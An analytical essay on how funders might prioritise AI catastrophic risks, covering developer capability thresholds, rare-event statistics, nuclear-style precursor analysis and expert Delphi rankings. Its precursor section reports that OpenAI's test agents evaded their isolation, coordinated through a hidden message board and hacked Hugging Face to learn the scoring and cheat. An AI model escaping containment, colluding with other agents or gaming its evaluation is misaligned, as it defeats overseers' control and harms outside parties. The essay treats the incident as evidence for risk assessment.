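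OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. The company initially limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

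The threshold clearly affected the release, but OpenAI had not revised its framework in time. In 2025 it expected to finish the revision before any model reached a Critical level. In mid-August 2026, when it already suspected that Astra had reached that level, it still described the revision as future work. It delayed parts of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September, about four weeks after raising the alarm, it judged its new safeguards sufficient. It had developed much of that protection during those four weeks.

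### Thresholds at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and in the EU Code

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4, from July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models.

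In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the change broke promises by Anthropic that people had relied on to make important decisions. GovAI judged that, on balance, it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Both can be right, because the more honest plan is also a weaker guarantee. An outside funder can no longer assume that Anthropic will provide all the protection it thinks a threshold in its policy calls for.

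Anthropic's thresholds resemble OpenAI's. Anthropic distinguishes help with known chemical or biological weapons from help with new ones, and asks whether a model could replace the scarce specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage later safety work, and a third covers automated research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power.

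Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic describes a model's abilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards in place, and then assesses the overall risk. The company must also explain whether it believes the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic (2026) described the reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. They extend the method beyond testing for a dangerous ability and towards estimating the consequences of that ability.

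Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says it explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable and applies some protection before a model reaches such a level. In April 2026 it added lower Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it is critical. A lower threshold makes a developer less likely to discover, as OpenAI nearly did, that it has a highly capable model and an unfinished plan. The same update raised the security standard for misuse risks to cover insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

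The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, limits their choice of hazards. Signatories must always assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. Touzet and colleagues note that the Code calls on signatories to model systemic risks, which means tracing how a model could lead to harm. Before they release a model, they must decide whether its risks are acceptable, but they set the tiers for judging this themselves, in measurable terms.

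### What measurability leaves out

OpenAI and the EU Code both rely on measurable thresholds, which favours some hazards over others. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what analysts can measure than on which scenarios matter most.

Cyberattacks easily meet a criterion of testability because a tester can ask a model to break into a browser and check whether it succeeded. Biological misuse is harder to test, since testers will not ask a model to cause a real epidemic, but the process divides into stages. OpenAI's tests cover the stages from the first idea to the release of the weapon and include questions about laboratory troubleshooting.

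Extreme concentration of power would probably fail OpenAI's criteria for listing a hazard. It is plausible and could well be irreversible, but there is no obvious way to measure whether a model would help a small group escape all checks on its power, because much depends on the group's position, the law and how other people respond. Better measurement alone would not get this hazard onto the list, because OpenAI counts deaths, injuries and money as severe harm, and the loss of political freedom would qualify only through its effects on those.

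OpenAI's treatment of nuclear weapons shows how the criterion applies to a hazard that nobody considers minor. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities from its tracked categories to its research categories. One reason was that a would-be bomb maker still needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which affects the size of the risk. Another was that no one can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which limits what OpenAI can know about the risk but does not reduce it.

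Anthropic acknowledges a similar choice. Its threshold for automated research mentions energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess". Its other, better reason is that faster AI research could bring on all the other threats sooner, so testing it gives some warning about them.

OpenAI also removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, which drew some criticism. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of the solutions lie with society. OpenAI still bans some political uses and investigates influence operations. However, the EU Code includes harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for it in September 2025, so other experts considered roughly the same hazard and decided that a threshold was feasible.

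The developers have a strong case for measurability when thresholds serve their main purpose of triggering stronger safeguards. Without a test, it would be unclear when to strengthen them, and a company under commercial pressure could always claim that it had not crossed the threshold. OpenAI also sets its high bar for severity so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The research categories can include hazards that lack good tests, and OpenAI notes that new risks may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

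None of this justifies using the list of thresholds to divide a research budget. If a hazard could be enormous and nobody can measure it, the next dollar may achieve more by developing a test for it than by improving one of many tests for cyberattacks. OpenAI has promised this kind of work on its research categories, but its framework gives no funding amount.

The favoured hazards are also becoming harder to measure. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the test could not measure the limit of its abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that it was becoming difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It concluded that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It is sensible to assume that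 a model might be dangerous when a test becomes unreliable, and developers could do the same for hazards that never had a good test.

### Where staff and computing power went in 2026

If developers spent according to their thresholds, most new safety resources in 2026 should have gone to hazards that had reached the highest levels. OpenAI's response to Astra partly fits this pattern, but a cyber evaluation in the summer complicates it. During the evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

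OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. For two weeks, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also required automated monitoring of all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The threshold therefore did move resources, but mainly by extending a response that also covered models further from the Critical level.

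OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. This is one of the few published figures for the cost of a safeguard. Readers cannot work out a safety budget from it, because OpenAI did not publish the size of the monitored workload, and the same monitoring guards against both attacks and loss of control.

Secure computing environments were also scarce after the incident. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into them first, while many other projects waited. This was real prioritisation because it delayed work the company could otherwise have done, but it gives little indication of how OpenAI ranks one hazard against another.

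ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the assignments of the outside experts OpenAI brought in. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. All four mainly address the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Under the 2025 framework, the abilities most closely tied to that risk, such as undermining safeguards and acting for long periods without direction, are only research categories. The incidents and a political commitment to outside assessment appear to have prompted this work before the framework's ranking did.

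In August 2026, Anthropic reportedly responded to incidents in its own tests by reassigning about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. That is a substantial change of priorities, but it does not correspond to any one threshold. Better security makes it harder to steal a model for a biological or cyber attack, whereas reliability and privacy work mostly serves other purposes. Counting all 150 people as spending on catastrophic risk would therefore overstate that spending.

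Developers can also put time into safety by delaying work on new models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report based on TechCrunch, says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said the decision did not depend on any safety incident. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* says it accepted a competitive disadvantage. Delays like these may be a developer's largest safety expense, but a count of safety staff or grants would miss them.

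People disagree about whether AI developers devote enough resources to safety overall. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a breakdown of safety spending by hazard. Such a breakdown would help to resolve the disagreement and would let outside funders see which hazards the developers neglect.

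### A move towards general thresholds

OpenAI's most recent proposals depend less on separate hazards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should document their evidence of safety before they continue any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and arranged safeguards by stage: isolation during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. This arrangement covers the period before release, when some of the year's incidents happened.

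At the end of November, Altman and Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared industry standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and making the first one depend on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

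Each company fears falling behind if it is more careful than the others. Separate frameworks cannot solve this problem, but a shared measure would help. Perplexity is a weak candidate on its own. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. Because perplexity measures general ability, a developer could use a perplexity threshold to decide when to strengthen its safeguards, but not whether to spend first on biological misuse, cyberattacks or loss of control.

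## Estimating the probability of a disaster that has not happened

A funder deciding which hazard to spend on first needs some idea of how probable each catastrophe is, and capability thresholds do not provide one. People have used general-purpose AI widely for about four years, and no AI hazard has caused a catastrophe in that time. This is weak evidence that catastrophes are not frequent, because four years without one would be unlikely if they were. Standard statistical methods can measure the strength of this evidence.

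### What four quiet years can show

If catastrophes happen at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year, the probability of seeing none in four years is e^(−4λ). At a rate of one a year, that probability is about 2%, so four years without a catastrophe are good evidence against a rate that high. At 0.1 a year, it is about 67%, so the same record provides almost no evidence about whether the rate is 0.1 or lower.

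The conventional upper bound is the rate at which a record this quiet would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−4λ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/4 ≈ 0.75 a year

At that rate, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 53%. Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound, because any higher rate would produce four quiet years less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true figure is probably close to 53%. Since ln(20) is almost exactly 3, the bound on the annual rate after *n* quiet years is about 3/*n*. It would take about 3,000 quiet years to bring it down to 1 in 1,000 a year.

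A funder who wants a best estimate instead of a bound can use Bayesian statistics. The analyst starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible rates chosen before looking at the record, and then adjusts the weights to fit what happened. The Jeffreys prior, a common choice when analysts know very little, favours low rates by weighting each rate in proportion to 1/√λ. After *k* events in *T* years, the adjusted weights give an average rate of (*k* + ½)/*T*. With no events in four years, the estimate is 0.5/4 = 0.125 catastrophes a year, or one every eight years.

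Laplace's rule of succession is older and simpler. It treats each year as a trial that either brings a catastrophe or doesn't, and initially assumes that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *s* catastrophes in *n* years, the probability of a catastrophe next year is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 1/6, or about 17%.

The bound is much higher than the two estimates because it is the highest rate the record does not rule out, whereas the estimates average over all possible rates. The estimates differ because they use different priors. Before any data arrive, Laplace's rule gives a catastrophe a 50% chance each year, and four years of data are too few to move that figure far. After a century without a catastrophe, the two methods would give about 0.5% and 1%, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

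Because neither prior contains any information about AI, the calculations cannot rank hazards. They give the same result for an AI-assisted pandemic, loss of control and an alien invasion, since none of these happened in the last four years.

They also assume that the rate of catastrophe stays constant. Suppose it has doubled every year instead. If the first year counts as one unit of risk, the four years add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units, and next year alone will bring 16. The upper bound on next year's rate rises from 0.75 to 3.2, which corresponds to a 96% chance of catastrophe, and the Jeffreys estimate rises from 0.125 to 0.53. If better safeguards had halved the rate every year, the upper bound on next year's probability would be about 10%. The record is identical in both cases, so the answer depends on the analyst's opinion about the trend. Laplace's rule cannot account for a trend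 because it treats the years as interchangeable.

A record with no disasters is even weaker evidence of low risk when the disaster is human extinction. In a 2020 review of how researchers estimate such risks, reprinted in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), Beard, Rowe and Fox describe an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. If humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to record it, so survivors always see a record without extinction, however high the risk was. This problem hardly affects estimates for a catastrophe that kills several million people, because it would leave plenty of witnesses.

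### Borrowing a record from other technologies

An analyst who cannot learn enough from AI's own record can use a reference class, a group of similar cases that do have a record. If one of 20 powerful technologies caused a catastrophe, that suggests a 5% chance that AI will cause one over its lifetime. A colleague may think only four of the 20 are comparable with AI, including the one that caused the catastrophe. Both lists may be reasonable, but the shorter one gives an estimate of 25%.

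The method assumes that AI resembles a typical member of the class in the features that determine the risk. This assumption is hard to defend for loss of control because very few earlier technologies could look for ways around the controls on them, so a class restricted to close matches would be almost empty.

Estimates of a risk can differ enormously even when the question is narrow and relevant records exist. Some virologists modify influenza viruses to study how they spread, and their critics worry that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. Beard, Rowe and Fox compare an estimate of this risk by Lipsitch and Inglesby with one by Fouchier. Both multiply the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that safety measures then fail to contain it, but the results differ by a factor of more than ten million. The dispute is partly about which past accidents count.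 Fouchier argued that estimates from historical data must allow for improving safety standards, and AI developers could make the same argument about data on models they have since replaced.

### Extrapolating from smaller losses

Small disasters are more common than large ones, often in a regular pattern that analysts can try to extend to sizes nobody has seen. A popular choice is the power law, in which the share of events with a loss of at least *x* is (*x*₀/*x*)^α. Here *x*₀ is the smallest loss on record, and the exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare.

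Suppose attacks that kill at least ten people happen ten times a year, and a funder wants to know how often attacks kill at least ten million, a million times as many. If the exponent α is 1, one attack in a million is that large, and one happens every 100,000 years on average; if α is 0.5, the share is one in a thousand, and one happens every century on average. Ten recorded attacks would not reliably distinguish between these exponents.

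Other curves give even more extreme answers. If deaths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100, an attack that kills ten million will effectively never happen. Beard, Rowe and Fox report that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a power law for deaths from biological attacks, whereas Bagus used an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. Love compared estimates for extreme solar storms and could conclude only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

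The choice of curve matters even more for expected loss. With an exponent of 0.5, each tenfold range of event sizes contributes about three times as much expected loss as the range below it. Nearly all the expected loss then comes from events larger than any on record, and the total depends on where the analyst chooses to end the curve.

Extrapolation assumes that the same process causes small and large losses. This may be roughly true of some cyberattacks, but a virus that spreads from person to person causes harm by a different process than a poisoned letter does. Loss of control has no suitable series of small losses to extrapolate from. Counting deaths that follow bad advice from a chatbot, for example, would not show how often AI systems will escape control.

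### How nuclear regulators learn from near misses

Precursors are smaller incidents or near misses that share causes with a feared catastrophe, and they can be used to estimate its probability. Beard, Rowe and Fox give the example of an asteroid strike with a true probability of 0.004 a year. A century of records would probably contain no strike, so a simple count would put the risk at zero. But near misses are more common. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has 100 times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about 100 asteroids pass through the circle for each one that hits the Earth. Astronomers would see about 40 of them in a century, and dividing by 100 gives the correct rate of 0.4 strikes a century.

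Analysts can calculate the ratio of near misses to hits from geometry for asteroids, but for most other hazards they have to build a model to estimate it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has done this for power stations through its *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, which reviews what goes wrong at American plants and ranks the events by conditional core damage probability, the chance of damage to the reactor core given what had already failed. For a fault that lasts for some time, the program calculates how much the fault increased that chance.

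Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and has two backup generators, each with a 1-in-50 chance of failing to start. If both fail, the core overheats. The conditional probability of core damage is 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 2,500. If one generator is already broken, the probability is 1 in 50. Even if the core is undamaged in both cases, damage was 50 times more likely in the second.

Analysts can add these probabilities. Suppose 1,000 years of reactor operation included 100 events with a 1 in 10,000 conditional probability of an accident and ten with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The sum is 0.02 expected accidents, or about 1 in 50,000 per year of reactor operation, although no accident occurred.

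The NRC counts a fault as a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by at least one in a million. Its list for 2024 includes emergency generators disabled by a failed component or a leaking gasket. An older NRC annual report recorded 138 precursors in a decade. As of that report, the most recent precursor with a core damage probability of at least 1 in 1,000 was at the Davis-Besse plant in 2002. Regulators therefore had 138 events to learn from in a decade with no meltdowns.

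Precursor analysis requires knowing which protections stand between an incident and a catastrophe, how often each fails, and whether one cause could disable several at once. If the two generators share a fuel tank, contaminated fuel could stop both, and the estimate of 1 in 2,500 is far too low. Engineers can at least test a generator hundreds of times to find out how often it fails.

### The 2026 incidents as precursors

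The most informative AI precursor so far is the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls isolating them from the internet and also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No person directed them to do this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

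METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents behaved. OpenAI had intended to keep them separate, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free computing credits. It had to rely on AI agents to read much of the material, and it called them often unreliable.

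An analyst using the NRC's approach would ask which protections failed. Isolation from the internet and separation between agents both failed, and the agents' own judgement did not stop them. Detection was slow. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue. OpenAI closed some of the routes in early July, and by 8 July agents had found others. Because AI agents can look for ways around a repair, their past failure rates predict future failures much less reliably than a generator's do.

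Other protections either held or were not tested. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the runs and quarantined the main model involved. Its customers' data and products were unaffected. The agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they were also trying to hurt people or keep control of the systems they had entered.

To turn the incident into a probability of catastrophe, an analyst would need to know how likely those remaining protections were to fail as well. METR lists several questions outside the scope of its investigation, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, and how effective the safeguards were. The calculation depends mainly on the answers to these questions. Suppose there are 30 such incidents a year. The expected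 rate of catastrophe is 0.03 a year if each incident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming one, but only three in a million a year if the chance is 1 in 10 million. The reports on the intrusion do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

After the incident, anyone who thought loss of control was improbable because AI agents would not break out of a test environment and attack another company without instructions should raise their estimate. Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, and The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

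Statistically, the 700 attacking agents are closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones, because they influenced one another through the same message board. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard developers look and how much they disclose, so a company with good monitoring may appear more dangerous than one with none.

The conditions were also unusual. The tests ran with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as a prototype never intended for release. Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Ordinary users should see this behaviour less often, but developers run their newest models internally first, so an estimate of loss-of-control risk has to include those conditions.

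A precursor record would also cover some hazards better than others. AI agents leave logs, and a company that has been hacked has reason to investigate. But someone who tries to make a pathogen with an AI system's help and gives up may leave no public trace, and a gradual concentration of power may involve no distinct incidents. Spending guided by precursors would therefore favour the more visible hazards, as capability thresholds do.

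Developers could make the record more useful. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The logs should also include the number of agents running and their conditions, because a count of incidents is hard to interpret without them. Even with these logs, developers could not estimate conditional probabilities precisely. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can diagram a power system and combine the failure rates of its parts, but cannot divide a modern AI model in the same way. They recommend estimating within wide bands, such as orders of magnitude. Developers could still use these estimates to rank incidents whose bands do not overlap.

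### Correcting for a flawed argument

Models of rare disasters often produce very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take such figures at face value. A calculated risk is the probability of catastrophe if the argument behind the calculation is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility that the argument is wrong:

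P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety analysis puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a million. There is a 1% chance that its argument contains a serious error, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about 11 in a million. This is about 11 times the figure in the analysis, and about 91% of it comes from the possibility of error.

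This affects where analysts should put their effort. If they refined the calculation until it gave 1 in a billion, the total would fall only from 11 to 10 in a million. If they instead checked the argument well enough to halve the chance of error, the total would fall to about 6 in a million.

A 1% chance of serious error is not unusually pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, although it may differ in other fields. Errors can come from the theory, the model or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

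The other input, the risk if the argument is wrong, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If that risk is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the example is only 1.1 in a million and the correction hardly matters.

Physicists calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance a year of creating a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a flaw: the argument relied on the Earth's survival so far without allowing for the anthropic shadow. When they corrected the flaw, they found a risk below one in a trillion a year, so the original conclusion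 that the risk was tiny still held.

One objection is that an error could as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated. That is a fair point about a calculated risk of 30%, but a risk of 1 in a million can fall by at most 1 in a million and could rise by far more. Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since no argument is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that independent arguments can reduce the problem. If two analyses each have a 1% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Two arguments that an AI model is safe would not be independent if both relied on its good behaviour in tests, because both would fail if the model had recognised the tests.

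The correction can also change how hazards compare. Suppose one hazard has a calculated risk of 1 in a million and another has 1 in a billion. With the same allowance for error, the risks become about 11 and 10 in a million, and the thousandfold difference almost disappears. A calculated risk of 1% would stay at about 1%. The correction therefore matters most when someone claims that a safeguard has made an AI hazard negligible.

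### Comparing the methods

Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed 67 published estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They rated each method for rigour, for how well it handles uncertainty, for accessibility (how easily a small research group can use it) and for its usefulness to decision-makers. The ratings are informal judgements, and these are some of them:

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
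|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation and simple models | low | low | high | low |
| Fault trees, which trace combinations of failures | medium | low | medium | medium |
| Bayesian networks, which link uncertain causes | medium to high | high | low | medium |
| Large scientific models, adapted to extreme cases | high | high | very low | high |
| One person's opinion | low to medium | very low | high | low |
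| Surveys of experts | medium | low | medium | low |
| Structured expert elicitation | medium to high | medium | low | medium |

The better methods generally take more time and skill. Adapted scientific models get the highest ratings overall, but they require a good model to adapt. Climate scientists and epidemiologists have such models, but nobody has one for loss of control. Bayesian networks can use near misses, which may suit AI as incident records improve. When evidence is scarce, however, their results depend heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions.

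In their review, Beard, Rowe and Fox found that how carefully researchers applied a method mattered more than which method they chose. Many researchers didn't state their uncertainty or explain their reasoning, even when this would have taken little extra work. All the reviewed sources that discussed the threat from AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion, often collected through unstructured surveys. Beard, Rowe and Fox recommended more structured ways of combining expert opinions on AI.

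## Ranking hazards by expert panels and forecasters

Funders who cannot calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe can ask experts to estimate it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 AI risks in late 2025 for a team from the University of Queensland and MIT's FutureTech research group. The results seem closer to what a funder wants than a national risk register, because they cover only AI and give each risk a probability of catastrophe. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed the design, but the team says the bank did not influence the data or the analysis.

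### How a Delphi study works

A Delphi study is a survey that experts answer several times. They give their answers and reasons anonymously, the organisers send everyone a summary of the group's responses, and each expert can then revise their answers. Anonymity stops famous or forceful participants from dominating, as they often do in meetings, and repeating the survey helps clear up misunderstandings.

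Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack at 1%, 5% and 40%. A summary of their reasoning shows that the third expert was counting any expensive attack, while the others counted only attacks that killed people. The third expert then lowers their estimate to 8%, and the remaining disagreement is about how likely such an attack is. But experts may also move towards the average because they dislike standing out, so agreement after three rounds does not show that the group is right.

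Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Only nine worked for a company developing frontier AI.

The experts chose the risks they knew about and rated only those, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk they rated, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

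They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short to avoid anchoring experts on a particular budget, and it acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

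MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* shows how the points become a score. It numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages them, weighted by the points. If an expert gives 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 30 to substantial, 25 to severe and 15 to catastrophic, the score is:

(10 × 1 + 20 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 25 × 4 + 15 × 5)/100 = 3.15

### The five highest-rated risks

These risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

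| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

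"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between companies or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation has its own category.

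The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, no risk fell below 5%, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these figures as if the risks were independent, because they did not ask for the joint probability and one event could count under several headings. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

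The team also asked who should deal with the risks. For most risks, the experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated users and the public as the most vulnerable. A philanthropic funder could take this as a reason to make others pay for some safeguards, for example by supporting work on regulation, instead of paying for them all itself.

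### How much the order means

The gap between first and fifth place is 0.05 points on a five-point scale. If each expert on false information had moved five of their 100 points up one level, that risk would have tied for first. A difference that small does not justify moving money from the fifth risk to the first.

The intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap too, even between dangerous capabilities and false information. The team calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new panels at random from the real raters and checking how much the average changes. Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, and it is fairly likely that this panel considered a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities more probable than one from false information. The other three risks cannot be ranked reliably from these data. Bootstrapping also measures only the variation that comes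 from who was on the panel, so a panel that agreed on a wrong answer would still get a narrow interval.

A different group of people rated each risk (120 for dangerous capabilities and 68 for competitive dynamics), which could also distort the ranking. If two hazards are equally dangerous, but the specialists in one are more pessimistic and give probabilities twice as high on every subject, their hazard will rank first. People may also choose to study a hazard because it worries them, which would inflate the ratings generally and could inflate some more than others. The study's data are public, so an analyst could check whether differences between the groups affect the ranking by comparing risks only among people who rated both.

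The categories also fit a funder's choices badly. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under either dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks. The weapons and cyberattacks category combines biological weapons, malware and autonomous weapons, so a funder cannot tell from the study whether to spend first on biosecurity or on cyber defence. Loss of control falls under several headings, including dangerous capabilities, AI misalignment and loss of human agency. Power centralisation mixes the danger of a small group escaping all checks with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, a much more ordinary problem.

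Competitive dynamics differs from hazards such as weapons and cyberattacks because it harms people by making other hazards more likely. For example, a race between developers could lead one of them to release a model hastily, which someone then uses in a cyberattack. Ranking competitive dynamics alongside those hazards puts a cause on the same list as its effects, so the probabilities count some of the same risk twice. It may still be a good target for spending, because slowing a race could reduce several hazards at once.

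### A million deaths or $100 billion

Mean severity is an average of level numbers, so it is a poor guide to expected loss. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm (1 to 99 deaths), while another has a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe (more than a million deaths). Both have a mean severity of 3, but the second has more than 500,000 expected deaths.

This affects the ranking of loss of control. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe from AI misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%, so it must have been about 17% under business as usual. That is well above the 12.8% for false information, which is in the top five while misalignment is not. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophes should rank the risks by the last of the five levels rather than by the average.

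Even that column mixes very different outcomes. MIT FutureTech's full published scale defines catastrophe separately for ten kinds of harm, and experts are instructed to use the highest level that applies. A risk can reach the top level by killing more than a million people, by costing at least $100 billion, or by causing "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent would value a life at $100,000. FEMA's figure for American counties is $11.6 million per life, which would make $100 billion equivalent to about 8,600 deaths. The same 15% could therefore describe a risk of mass death or of a large financial loss.

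Losses can also easily reach the financial threshold gradually. One expert wrote that it would be extremely difficult to keep losses from biased AI systems below $20 billion a year. That comes to $100 billion over five years, so accumulated losses from unfair hiring and lending decisions could count as a catastrophe. Some of the other experts may have reasoned the same way, which would help explain why every risk on the list, including toxic content, still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations.

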